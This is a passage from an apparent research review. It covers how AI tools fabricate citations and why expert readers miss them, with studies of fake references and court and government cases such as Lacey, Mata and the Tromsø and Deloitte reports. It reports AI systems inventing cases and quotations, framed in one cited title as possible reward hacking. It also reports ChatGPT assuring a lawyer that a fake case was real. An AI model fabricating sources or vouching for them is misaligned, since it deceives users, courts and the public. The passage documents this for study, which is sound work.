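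In law, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* cites a study by Magesh and colleagues of commercial research tools that search case law before they answer. The tools gave answers that were false or that their source didn't support 17% to 33% of the time. This range covers all such answers, not only those with invented cases.

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on questions from Thai court decisions, with and without a tool for searching the statutes. With the tool, 27 models gave better answers and six gave worse ones. The best model scored 7.78 out of 10 on the Thai Bar Council's marking scheme. That score reflects the verdict and the reasoning, so it doesn't measure how often models invent citations.

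### What the inventions contain

Ansari classified the 100 fabricated references from NeurIPS 2025, giving each a main code and a second one.

| Kind | Main code | Second code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wholly invented | 66 | 1 |
| Partly corrupted | 27 | 3 |
| Borrowed identifier | 4 | 29 |
| Unfilled template | 2 | 4 |
| Plausible title for a work that doesn't exist | 1 | 63 |

Many of the wholly invented references have titles that suit their field. One is "EST: Event spatio-temporal transformer for object recognition with event cameras", supposedly from a 2023 signal-processing conference. Event cameras and transformers are both real research topics. A third of the references have an identifier that leads to a different real paper.

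One of the partly corrupted references names nine power engineers who did publish a paper together in 2020, but gives the wrong title, volume, issue and page numbers. Anyone who knew of the collaboration might have found the reference more convincing.

Ansari was the only coder, so nobody knows whether another person would have sorted the references the same way. The categories also overlap. A total fabrication has a fake identifier by definition, yet Ansari describes a reference with a working arXiv number as a total fabrication that also borrows an identifier. Ansari's main finding, that all 100 references combine several kinds of deception, follows from the decision to give every reference a second code. Most of those second codes record only that an invented title sounds plausible.

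The bigger limitation is still that Ansari has no fakes that reviewers caught to compare with, and so can't show that plausible titles or working links helped the others get through. Besides the two unfilled templates, at least one fake that got through should have looked odd to anybody, because it lists its authors as "John Smith and Jane Doe".

Researchers also disagree about how much of a fake reference comes from real works. Ansari concludes from the 66% that models mostly invent references outright and seldom corrupt real ones. Naser concludes nearly the opposite, because only 6% of the references below the strict line scored under 30. Naser takes a score that low to mean no detectable resemblance to any indexed work. Another 58% were the probable real papers that scored 65 to 79, and 31% were "near misses" that scored 50 to 64.

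Naser's near misses are weaker evidence than they seem that models corrupt real references. An invented title gets 30 points if half of the distinct words across it and a real title appear in both, and 20 more if the years match. Those 50 points make it a near miss, even if the model drew nothing from that paper. With millions of papers in the databases, a fake title made of ordinary technical terms will often overlap with a real one. Many fakes probably combine pieces that are common across a field, rather than being pure inventions or damaged copies of one paper.

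### Different fakes each time

When researchers repeat a request, models repeat real references more often than fake ones. Xu and colleagues gave models the same prompt several times and calculated the share of titles that were repeats. This share reached 58% for real papers in the most consistent model and never exceeded 23% for fake ones. The most repeated real papers were famous, such as the one that introduced U-Net, a standard method for analysing medical images. In Naser's audit, 16.5% of titles that only one model produced matched a real work, compared with 95.6% of titles that three or more models produced.

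Topaz and colleagues also tested whether models repeat fakes that are already in print, using the 50 of their 69 passages that had originally contained a fabricated reference. The models usually invented something else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the new titles had an average similarity of 0.34 to the printed fakes, and the identifiers almost never matched. An expert who has seen one fake will therefore seldom recognise the next, and a list of known fakes would catch few new ones. One exception is a NeurIPS fake that Ansari traced to the first version of an earlier preprint, whose authors later corrected it. Ansari suspects that a model had learned it from there.

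### Whose names appear

The evidence on author names in invented references comes from a much larger collection. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, compared the names in references from arXiv preprints with the profiles of real researchers. These references had passed the preprints' authors but not necessarily a reviewer, so the sample is less selective than Ansari's. Zhao and colleagues couldn't tell which individual references were fake, so they measured how many references they failed to match before language models came into wide use, treated the later excess as hallucinations, and estimated the traits of that excess statistically.

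The names in hallucinated references were 22.2% less likely to match any researcher's profile than those in real ones. The names that did match belonged to more prominent researchers, who had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those named in comparable real references. The names were also somewhat more likely to be male.

Both results make sense if a model fills in names typical of a field. Where no famous name fits, it can combine common first names and surnames into a person who doesn't exist. Famous names give false reassurance to a reviewer who judges references by whether the names are familiar. Unknown names are weak evidence of fabrication at best, since real reference lists also include people the reviewer has never heard of.

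Zhao and colleagues also found that hallucinated references list fewer authors, though real research teams have been growing, and follow the usual author order less closely. In many sciences the last author is the senior researcher who runs the laboratory, and tends to have published more than the first author. The share of references that fit this pattern was 12 percentage points lower among the hallucinated ones. The models apparently learn which names belong to a field better than they learn how those people work together. A specialist could notice a well-known laboratory head in the wrong position, but only by reading the author list closely.

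The real papers that models choose aren't typical either. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises experiments by Algaba and colleagues in which generated reference lists favoured highly cited and recent papers, short titles and prestigious venues. In Naser's audit, the median confirmed reference had between 359 and 1,133 citations, depending on the model, compared with a usual median of 50 to 100 in the four fields. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) compares the citations that models and human authors chose for the same passages. It reports that the preference depends on what the citation is for, and that models were less critical of the work they cited. Perhaps reviewers should be suspicious of a reference list that leans towards famous work, although plenty of human authors write such lists too.

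### How much the surface gives away

Naser tested whether these small differences are enough to identify a fake without looking anything up. A program received 27 features of each reference, such as title length, number of authors, year and whether there was a DOI. It classified 79% of references correctly, whereas calling every reference real would have been right 58% of the time. Given a random real reference and a random fake one, it ranked the fake as more suspicious 88% of the time. For models whose output it hadn't seen in training, this figure fell to 83% on average, and to 67% for Kimi K2.5.

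These figures use the strict cutoff of 80 points, so many of the "fakes" were probably real papers with errors. Author names also counted towards the score that separated real from fake, so the program may have partly learned how Naser's scoring works.

Even so, the fakes in this audit differed from real references. They listed fewer authors on average (1.8 against 2.1), and only 5% used "et al.", against 22% of real ones. But the program needed tens of thousands of labelled examples and had to combine many features to make use of such differences. Given one fake and one real reference, a program using only the best single feature, the year of the cited work, would pick out the fake just 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Reviewers who read a reference list carefully have clues of about this strength, plus whatever they remember of the literature.

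## Case reports from the courts

Court records are unusually direct evidence about expert readers because lawyers who file fabricated citations, unlike peer reviewers who miss them, have to explain themselves. A judge who finds one usually issues an order to show cause, which requires the lawyers to say why the court shouldn't punish them. In their answers, which are often sworn, the lawyers describe who wrote the brief, who read it and what each of them checked.

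### Lacey v. State Farm

Michael Wilner, a retired federal magistrate judge, has given the clearest account of an expert almost being fooled. In April 2025 he was the special master in an insurance dispute in Los Angeles, appointed by the court to manage part of the case. The two sides disagreed about which internal documents State Farm could withhold as privileged, so he asked each for a brief.

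A senior lawyer for the plaintiff, who was busy preparing for another trial, made an outline with help from three AI tools: CoCounsel and Westlaw's AI research tool, which are made for lawyers, and Google's Gemini. He sent the outline to colleagues at a second firm without mentioning the AI. They added most of the case law themselves but kept some of his citations, which nobody at either firm checked.

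The ten-page brief, with 27 citations, reached Wilner around noon on 14 April. He was "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by its authorities, so he looked up several on Westlaw. One was *National Steel Products v. Superior Court*, a real California decision from 1985. The brief quoted it as saying that an insurer's internal memoranda aren't privileged unless a lawyer wrote or requested them for legal advice. The opinion contains no such sentence. The brief also cited "Booth v. Allstate Ins. Co." for the rule that an insurer can't use privilege to hide evidence of bad faith. Wilner searched by volume and page, then for any case with both names in its title, and found nothing either time.

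Wilner emailed the lawyers at about four o'clock. Two hours later they sent a new version, with a genuine quotation from *National Steel* (but the wrong page number) and an Arizona decision in place of Booth. The new version still had about half a dozen AI errors. Wilner learned of those only after he had ordered the lawyers to explain themselves and told a senior lawyer to check every citation personally. About nine of the 27 citations turned out to be wrong. "Davis v. City of Santa Ana" didn't exist either, and two real cases came with invented quotations about using privilege as both a sword and a shield.

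Wilner threw out the plaintiff's briefs on the issue and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. He was most scared by how close he had come to including the fake citations in a judicial order.

The plaintiff's lawyers fit the explanation that experts miss fabricated citations because they never look at them. Wilner did look, and the fakes convinced him when he read them. He searched for the cases because they seemed useful, and he might never have looked them up if they had supported some minor point. He flagged only two of the roughly nine errors.

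The invented law was close to the real law. The senior lawyer told Wilner that the fake case Booth stated a correct rule. Wilner accepted that the hallucinations "weren't too far off the mark", but he thought this was a weak excuse. Someone who knew privilege law well would have found most of the brief familiar and correct, so expertise may have made the fakes more convincing.

A small random check would probably have caught the errors in the brief before it was filed. If nine of 27 citations are wrong, someone who picks five at random and checks each one fully, including quotations and page numbers, has an 89% chance of finding at least one error. State Farm's lawyers had no chance to find the errors first, because both sides submitted their briefs at the same time.

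### Mata v. Avianca

In *Mata*, a 2023 case, two New York lawyers cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and the opposing lawyers were the first to notice. Avianca had asked the court to dismiss a passenger's injury claim because it was filed too late. The passenger's lawyers replied with cases that seemed to show that a bankruptcy pauses the time limit. Avianca's lawyers couldn't find most of them and told the court. Judge Castel couldn't find them either, and ordered the passenger's lawyers to file copies.

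The lawyer who had done the research went back to ChatGPT for the text of the decisions, and his colleague filed what it produced. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions about such errors, lists six invented decisions, including "Shaboon v. Egyptair" and "Petersen v. Iran Air". The airlines are real, and the opinions included courts, dates, quotations and citations to other cases that don't exist.

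The fabricated opinions were much less convincing in full than as one-line citations, which only have to follow a format. An opinion has to stay consistent for several pages, and a 2023 model couldn't manage that. "Varghese" starts as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese and turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese, whom an airline had kept off an overbooked flight. His bankruptcy changes from one legal type to another without explanation. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish". An attentive reader had reason to doubt the case, so the lawyers' decision to file it suggests neglect more than a good forgery, although the lawyer who had done the research did ask ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it answered that it was.

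### Fakes that every lawyer missed

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a fee dispute between a lawyer and a Mississippi town, both sides cited fake cases in their briefs. The June 2026 *Sanctions Order* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi lists six, four from the city and two from Withers. No lawyer alerted the court. Judge Sharion Aycock discovered the fakes when she read the briefs and couldn't locate the cases.

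Three of the city's fake cases had convincing docket numbers in the local style, which ends with the initials of the judges assigned to a case. The number for one of them, "Buckner v. Walker", includes the initials SA, as does the number for *Withers* itself, so the city had apparently attributed a fake decision to Aycock, the judge hearing the case.

The city's lead lawyer, from Texas, had used a research program that wasn't designed for Mississippi law, and she had ignored her firm's rule that lawyers must verify the program's results. Withers's lead lawyer, from Louisiana, had drafted her brief with an AI program and told the court that she hadn't known such programs could invent cases. Aycock didn't believe her. Each side also had a local lawyer whose signature appeared on the filings. One had discussed the arguments with her colleague but never looked at the citations, and the other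 hadn't read the documents before letting his colleague sign for him.

All four learned from the judge's order that their own filings contained fakes. None of them had run a check that would have caught even a cruder fake. Withers's local lawyer then reviewed everything her side had filed and found misstatements of law, a false quotation and a second citation of one of the fake cases. Two months after apologising to Aycock, Withers's lead lawyer filed more fakes in a bankruptcy case in Louisiana.

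The lawyer in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the California appeal with 21 fabricated quotations, had used ChatGPT to improve his own draft and then used other AI programs to check it for errors. He didn't read the finished text before filing it. The appeals court, not the opposing lawyers, discovered the fabrications.

*Nuvola v. Wright*, the Minnesota case of November 2025, is the clearest example of an opponent failing to check citations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side* reprints the key passages of the ruling. The opposing lawyer admitted that he hadn't reviewed the cases in the brief he was answering. Judge Laurie Miller found the fakes after the hearing, when she looked up the main cases to check each side's reading of them. Like Wilner, she was doing ordinary legal research and had no particular suspicion.

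A brief in *Landberg v. City of New York*, an appeal over a fall on a loose brick, cited at least three cases that appear to be fictitious and misrepresented ten more. The appeals judges noticed this while preparing for the hearing in 2026. The city's lawyer told the judges that she had read all the briefs but hadn't concentrated on that part because "it was not our issue". The property owner's lawyer hadn't noticed that a legal standard in the brief was wrong. The city and the property owner still won the appeal.

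Lawyers don't always check their citations, even after they've been caught citing fake cases. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes *LeTennier*, a New York foreclosure case in which the lender's lawyers found that six cases in the borrower's opening brief didn't exist. The borrower's lawyer blamed formatting errors and cited more fake cases, for an eventual total of 23. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that a lawyer in Alabama promised not to repeat the mistake, then cited nonexistent cases in the next sentence. Masnick's *ai hallucinations* describes lawyers for an anti-pornography group whose corrected brief contained more fake cases. These lawyers knew some of their citations were fake, which should have made them suspicious of the others, however plausible they looked.

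### Judges who relied on fakes

Unlike Wilner, who caught the fakes before he ruled, the trial judge in the Georgia divorce case *Shahid v. Esaam* signed an order that relied on two cases that don't exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order. When the wife pointed out the fakes on appeal, the husband's lawyer answered with a brief that contained more. In June 2025 the appeals court vacated the order. *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* (Belanger, 2025) describes the trial judge's order as apparently the first known ruling for a side that relied on fake AI citations.

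American judges often ask the winning side to draft an order, and a busy judge may check mainly that the draft reaches the right result. The California dispute over a dog went wrong in the same way, though the fake citations there came first from the other side. Reason's *AI in Court* notes that the appeals court still upheld the order, and that the losing side's lawyer hadn't spotted the fakes in time.

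In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained errors introduced by their staff. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. A lawyer for the company wrote to tell him that his opinion misstated the outcomes of some cases and attributed quotations to decisions that didn't contain them. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes. His order named people who weren't parties to the case and quoted words that weren't in the law, and the state's lawyers asked him to clarify it. In letters that Senator Charles Grassley released that October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

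In both federal cases and in *Shahid*, the losing side found the errors. A losing party has a strong reason to read the ruling closely and already knows the case. The wrong names in Wingate's order would have been obvious to anyone involved, but a false quotation takes more work to find, even for lawyers who know the decision.

Citations to fake cases can also remain in legal databases after a court has exposed them, because judges cite them when explaining what a lawyer did wrong. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes how Westlaw and Lexis, the two main legal databases, label fake citations inside real decisions. Someone who searches for a fake case may find a real opinion that mentions it, and could mistake this for confirmation that the case exists if they don't open the opinion.

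Web searches can also produce invented citations. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior Crown prosecutor in England who cited an invented case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer shown during an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

### Real cases with invented contents

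A lawyer who only confirms that each case exists will miss false quotations and misrepresented sources. Advocate's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a search in KeyCite, Westlaw's service for checking whether a decision is still good law, won't reveal that a real case has been cited for the wrong rule. A lawyer who skims the case may miss the error too, since the case often concerns a related subject.

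In *Flycatcher*, another New York case that NYSBA describes, the opposing lawyers found 13 fake citations in the filings, along with invented quotations attributed to eight real cases. The fake citations may have made them suspicious enough to check the real opinions too. If so, the same false quotations might have gone unnoticed in a brief that cited only real cases.

These errors may be becoming more common relative to invented cases. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes a February 2026 opinion in which the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law. According to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*, a federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case because of "inaccurate and fictitious" citations and holdings in three filings. This shift would make sense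 if newer models invent fewer cases outright and lawyers have learned to search for a case's name but still don't read the opinion.

Social Science Space looked at incidents up to December 2025 and found that fabricated citations were the most common kind of error caught, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations. But nonexistent cases are easier to catch than misrepresented ones, so they would probably lead such a list even if misrepresented cases were more common in the filings.

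### What the Charlotin database counts

Most totals in news reports come from a database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, started in 2025 after he realised how little data there was. It contained 1,455 cases worldwide on 17 May 2026. Robert (2026) reported the latest figure, 2,334, on 23 November in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

A case qualifies if a court or tribunal has "explicitly found (or implied)" that a party relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the alleged use of AI. He says the database doesn't track all fake citations. A fake appears in it only if somebody notices it, a judge writes about it, and Charlotin or one of his contacts comes across the decision. The criteria therefore exclude documents in which every reader missed the fakes, which are the most relevant for explaining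 why experts accept fakes.

The number of new cases has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. He may be right, but the count would also fall if errors had become harder to notice. The counts for recent quarters may still rise, because he is probably still adding older cases. The database gained 879 cases between May and November, but judging by the quarterly figures, only about 700 of them date from that period.

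Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, calculates about one documented hallucination for every 41,000 cases filed in the United States since the start of 2023. It adds that the true rate is almost certainly higher. Nobody has measured what share of affected cases courts notice. If they notice half, the true rate is about one in 20,000, and if they notice one in twenty, it is about one in 2,000.

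People who represent themselves account for more of the cases than lawyers do. Vaquill, a legal data company, counted the American entries in the database in October 2026. The law firm MBHB had done the same for an early worldwide version in *AI Hallucination in Legal Cases Remain a Problem*. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) is a separate British list that includes suspected and disputed cases.

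| Count | Cases | Self-represented | Lawyers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MBHB, worldwide, early version | 129 | 62 (48%) | 59 (46%) |
| Vaquill, United States, October 2026 | 1,492 | 885 (59%) | 587 (39%) |
| Lee, United Kingdom, October 2026 | 100 | 64 (64%) | 18 (18%) |

The remaining cases involve experts, judges, mixed groups or people whose role is unclear. The number of American cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

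These shares don't show which group makes more errors, because nobody knows how many filings in each group used AI, and judges may examine the two groups differently. Lee quotes one judge who urges "extreme caution" when people without lawyers cite earlier cases. A judge who trusts lawyers more will check their citations less and find fewer fakes in them. A self-represented person's filing can still be evidence about expert readers, since any lawyer on the other side also had to read it.

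### Who makes the discovery

No one seems to have published a count of who finds the fabricated citations. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, found 22 cases from about one month in which courts or opposing parties had discovered nonexistent citations, but it didn't count the two separately. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society reviewed the orders in 114 American cases involving lawyers to find out who had submitted the fakes and which firms they worked for.

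Opponents found the fabrications in *Mata*, *Shahid*, *LeTennier* and *Flycatcher*, while judges or a special master found them in *Lacey*, *Noland*, *Nuvola*, *Withers* and *Landberg*. These cases can't show how often each group finds fabrications first, because cases in which every lawyer missed them attract more attention. A lawyer who spots a fabrication early may also phone the other side, who then withdraw the brief before any judge writes about it.

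In nearly all the cases where the method is known, people discovered the fabrication by looking something up. Wilner, Miller, Aycock and Avianca's lawyers all tried to find the cited cases and failed. None of them reported that a citation had looked wrong on the page. The theory predicts this, but the evidence is weak because judges mostly record that they couldn't find a case and seldom explain why they looked for it.

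### Must lawyers check their opponents' citations?

The argument against requiring lawyers to check the other side's citations is mostly about cost. Law professor Eugene Volokh first thought that lawyers need only read the cases critical to an opponent's argument. Even with software that flags suspicious citations, someone has to make sure each apparent error isn't a typo and then write it up, and the client pays for that time. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* adds that lawyers must report serious misconduct they know about, but have no general duty to investigate every filing by an opponent.

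Several judges have nonetheless said that they expect lawyers to check the other side's citations. In *Elizondo v. City of Laredo*, a federal judge in Texas warned in July 2025 that undetected errors could lead to outcomes that the law doesn't support. Aycock quoted that warning with approval in a December 2025 case and told parties to flag AI misuse from then on. Miller went further in *Nuvola* and called a basic check of the other side's cases an obligation. The judges in *Landberg* based the duty on a lawyer's role as an officer of the court, which includes helping the court reach a correct decision. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* instead bases it on the duty of competence, since a client is entitled to a lawyer who has checked the law the other side relies on.

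So far, lawyers who fail in this duty have faced few consequences. Miller and the *Elizondo* judge both said that the lawyers' failure to notice didn't merit sanctions, and the *Landberg* judges rebuked the defence lawyers much less harshly than the lawyer who had cited the fakes. In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, the Seventh Circuit found that about half the cases in a brief either didn't exist or were wrongly attributed to that court. It fined the lawyer responsible $5,000 but told the government's lawyers only that they could have been more diligent. Volokh now advises lawyers to run checking software on their opponents' filings, mainly because judges get annoyed with those who don't.

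His original rule would have caught the fakes in *Lacey* that mattered most to the argument. It would have missed many of the fakes in *Landberg*, where the owner's lawyer acknowledged that even citations for general principles had needed checking. Those misses matter little if the check is meant only to protect the client, because a fake that supports an undisputed point does little damage. The *Landberg* defendants won without noticing any of the fakes. But every fake matters if the check is also meant to protect the law, because later lawyers may repeat whatever a court adopts. Miller was concerned with protecting the law when she wrote that fake citations threaten the integrity of the common law, which develops as courts cite earlier decisions.

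A random check would be a quicker compromise. A lawyer who opens five citations at random in an opponent's brief will usually catch a brief as bad as the one in *Lacey*, but would find a single fake among 27 citations only 19% of the time.

Courts also affect how much lawyers gain by checking their opponents' citations. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), one firm that found fakes in an opponent's filings received $59,500. The *Noland* court, by contrast, refused to award fees to lawyers who hadn't noticed the fakes. A new Florida rule puts the burden on the filer, who must verify in the filing that its authorities exist and its citations are accurate. But a lawyer who reports fakes can't count on the court to act. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a bankruptcy appeal in which the Seventh Circuit only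 reminded a lawyer to take care. Judge Hamilton dissented, finding "an astonishing number" of wrong and hallucinated citations, and wanted sanctions.

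## Case reports from government and consultancy documents

The officials who commission a government report usually read it before publication, but nobody is obliged to look up its references. Unlike a court filing, the report has no opposing side that must answer it and no judge who must rule on it. In 2025, readers still found false references in official documents in the United States, Australia, Norway, Canada and the European Union.

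### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

In May 2025 a commission led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a 73-page report on the causes of chronic disease in children. It was meant to be the basis for a national strategy due that August, and Kennedy promoted it as "gold-standard" science. A week later, NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist* reported that seven of the commission's sources didn't appear to exist.

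One of the invented papers was about how American teenagers' mental health and drug use had changed during the COVID-19 pandemic, supposedly by the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes and others in *JAMA Pediatrics*, volume 176, issue 12. Keyes studies this subject, and the issue is real and dates from December 2022, a believable time for such a paper. But the paper isn't in that issue, and the DOI doesn't work. Two more of the invented papers, on drug advertising and children's prescriptions, were attributed to journals that might well have published them.

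According to Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.’s ‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Fake Studies*, the NOTUS reporters spent five days checking all 522 citations. They tried links, searched for titles, read journals' tables of contents and wrote to the named authors. Keyes and Harold Farber, a lung specialist, denied writing the papers attributed to them. A university spokesperson denied it on behalf of the psychiatrist Robert Findling.

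The reporters also found misrepresented sources. The report cited one review as showing that therapy works at least as well as psychiatric drugs, but a statistician who had worked on the review said it hadn't covered therapy at all. Another researcher said her sleep study, cited as evidence about children, was about college students. The administration removed the seven references and called the problems "minor citation and formatting errors".

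### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review independently whether the Targeted Compliance Framework worked as intended. The framework governs penalties for welfare recipients who miss obligations such as appointments. The department accepted the 237-page report, paid for it and published it in July 2025.

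Letters released by the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that the report cited two books that the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford never wrote. It cited one of them, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State* (2021), on five different pages, with page numbers. Crawford had written *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution* and blog posts with titles similar to the invented ones. The report also cited an article by Terry Carney with the correct journal, volume and issue but the wrong title, and it included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment.

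Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, told journalists about the errors in Deloitte's report for the Australian government (Fortune, 2025). He knew the field, and some of the scholars cited were his colleagues. He says the report's authors used his colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy" without reading it (AM 920 The Answer, *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*).

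Deloitte at first described the errors to the department as poorly transcribed references. In September it told the finance department that it had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department had agreed to the use of AI only for analysing computer code. It demanded back the last instalment, A$97,587 of the roughly A$440,000 fee, and Deloitte gave a partial refund. The firm also corrected the footnotes and the case summary. In an apology that October, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

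### The Tromsø school report

The best account of how false references get through an organisation comes from Tromsø, a city in northern Norway. In February 2025 the municipality proposed closing eight schools and opened a public consultation. The background document included a chapter on research, and PwC's *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune* (2025), an evaluation the municipality commissioned, lists seven invented works in that chapter.

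One fabricated reference was to a 2018 book called *Kvalitet i skolen* ("Quality in School"), credited to Thomas Nordahl, a real professor, and to Cappelen Damm, a real publisher. Another, credited to the education professor Peder Haug, was titled "Inclusion and quality in kindergarten and school". Haug's actual 2014 book is called *Inclusion*. Utdanningsnytt's *The school scandal in Tromsø* (2025) reports that only seven of the chapter's 18 references could be traced. Of the other 11, the four that PwC didn't list may be real works with faulty details.

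The project group had written a text about school size, used ChatGPT to summarise it, and only then asked ChatGPT for sources. Each writer was responsible for checking their own work. Somebody left a comment in the draft asking whether AI had generated the sources, but nobody followed it up. The finished documents went to senior managers, including the municipality's chief executive, who received them on a Friday for a presentation the following Monday. PwC concluded that the managers' reading was too general to catch such errors.

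Staff in teacher education at the local university caught the fabricated citations while preparing a response to the consultation. They couldn't find the cited works and told the press. In *Skolen min*, Giske, Skog and colleagues (2026) describe how their newspaper, iTromsø, then searched library catalogues and the national register of research, and phoned the supposed authors. The newspaper later obtained the chat logs, in which the project leader had told ChatGPT not to check the text and sources. The municipality withdrew the proposal. Its education director and chief executive lost their jobs, though by then the municipality was also in trouble over unlawful contracts.

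### Two reports in Newfoundland and Labrador

In August 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published its Education Accord, a ten-year plan for schools and universities. Two education professors had led the work for 18 months. Two weeks after publication, the public broadcaster CBC reported that at least 15 of the plan's roughly 450 sources didn't exist. According to Plagiarism Today's *Education Plan Cites Nonexistent Sources* (2025), one was a 2008 film called *Schoolyard Games*, a made-up example in the University of Victoria's style guide of how to cite a film. The reference is correctly formatted, and someone who searched for the title could find the style guide and mistake it for confirmation that the film exists.

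The education minister told VOCM (2025), a local radio station, that it was "preposterous" to think AI had generated the report. A new government later said AI had generated the faulty references. According to The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government*, the two professors believe the errors arose after they handed in their text. The government took the report offline and hired an outside firm to check every reference.

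The second report was a staffing plan for the province's health service, which Deloitte prepared for nearly C$1.6 million. The health department published it in May 2025. Almost six months later, after the Education Accord scandal, The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* showed that at least four of the papers the plan cited appeared not to exist.

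One fabricated citation in Deloitte's Newfoundland and Labrador healthcare report was "The cost-effectiveness of a rural retention program for registered nurses in Canada". Martha MacLeod, a supposed co-author, said her team had studied rural nursing but had never done a cost-effectiveness analysis or had the financial data for one. Gail Tomblin Murphy, named on another cited paper, had worked with only three of her six supposed co-authors. A third reference, on stress among respiratory therapists, had an identifier that linked to a different article in the cited journal. In The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*, the firm says it used AI only to support a small number of citations and would correct them.

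### The EU's cybersecurity reports

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, publishes a yearly overview of digital threats. In *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025*, Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues (2025) thank many specialists for feedback and validation, including the national liaison officers and the network of teams that respond to cyberattacks. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, found some passages unconvincing and clicked on the footnote links, many of which didn't work. heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports* counts 26 bad footnotes out of 492 in one of two affected reports.

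One broken link, supposedly to a Microsoft page about a Russian hacking group, had "APT29" in its address. Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard, although APT29 is a common name for it. Only a specialist would notice this mismatch by reading, but Christian Dietrich, one of the researchers, said "all it would have taken was one click" to discover that the link was dead.

A dead link doesn't prove a source was invented, because pages move. ENISA blamed human error and said it had allowed AI to make "minor editorial revisions", so some of the links may be damaged versions of real ones. According to the report's log, the agency edited references in December 2025 and again in January 2026.

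### Checking without an opponent

| Document | Bad references found | Time until discovery | Who found them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Make America Healthy Again" report | 7 of 522 | 1 week | Journalists |
| Deloitte, Australia | At least 4 | About 7 weeks | A welfare-law researcher |
| Tromsø school report | 7 of 18 | 5 weeks | Teacher-education staff |
| Education Accord | At least 15 of about 450 | 2 weeks | Journalists |
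| Deloitte, Newfoundland | At least 4 | Almost 6 months | Journalists |
| ENISA threat report | 26 of 492 | 1 to 3 months, going by the first logged correction | Cybersecurity researchers |

In court, opposing lawyers have a client who benefits if a citation turns out to be false, and some readers of these documents had a similar motive. The Tromsø proposal threatened schools, so people were already preparing objections to it, and Kennedy's report was politically contentious. The Newfoundland staffing plan had no obvious adversary, and its false references went undetected longest. Reporters checked it only after another document had caused a scandal. There may be many more false references in uncontroversial technical reports that nobody has had a reason to examine.

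For four of the six documents, supposed authors denied writing works cited in them. They all seem to have learned of the false references from somebody who was already suspicious. But their denials were better evidence than a failed search, and MacLeod could explain why her supposed paper couldn't exist. Familiar names reassure casual readers, but anyone suspicious can contact the people named. NOTUS couldn't do this for the paper on ADHD drugs in Kennedy's report, because it couldn't find a researcher in the field who matched the first author.

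Long reference lists make quick checks much less effective. Checking five random references would have had a 95% chance of turning up an invented one in the Tromsø chapter, but only a 7% chance in Kennedy's report. A 90% chance in Kennedy's report would have required checking about 145 references. Checking a legal brief like the one in *Lacey*, with 27 citations, takes far less work.

The people who approved these documents mostly seem not to have looked at the references. ENISA's reviewers missed dead links, and the Tromsø managers had a weekend to read the whole proposal. The anonymous comment in the Tromsø draft suggests that at least one colleague did look and wasn't fooled. There is less evidence here than in the court cases. PwC interviewed the people involved in Tromsø, but Deloitte didn't say in its apology which checks its staff skipped.

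Sometimes no one has the power to investigate. Ricochet and The Independent reported in 2026 that Newfoundland's accounting regulator had turned down a complaint about the staffing plan. The province had hired Deloitte's consulting company, which isn't registered as an accounting firm, so the regulator had no jurisdiction.

### Did the conclusions stand?

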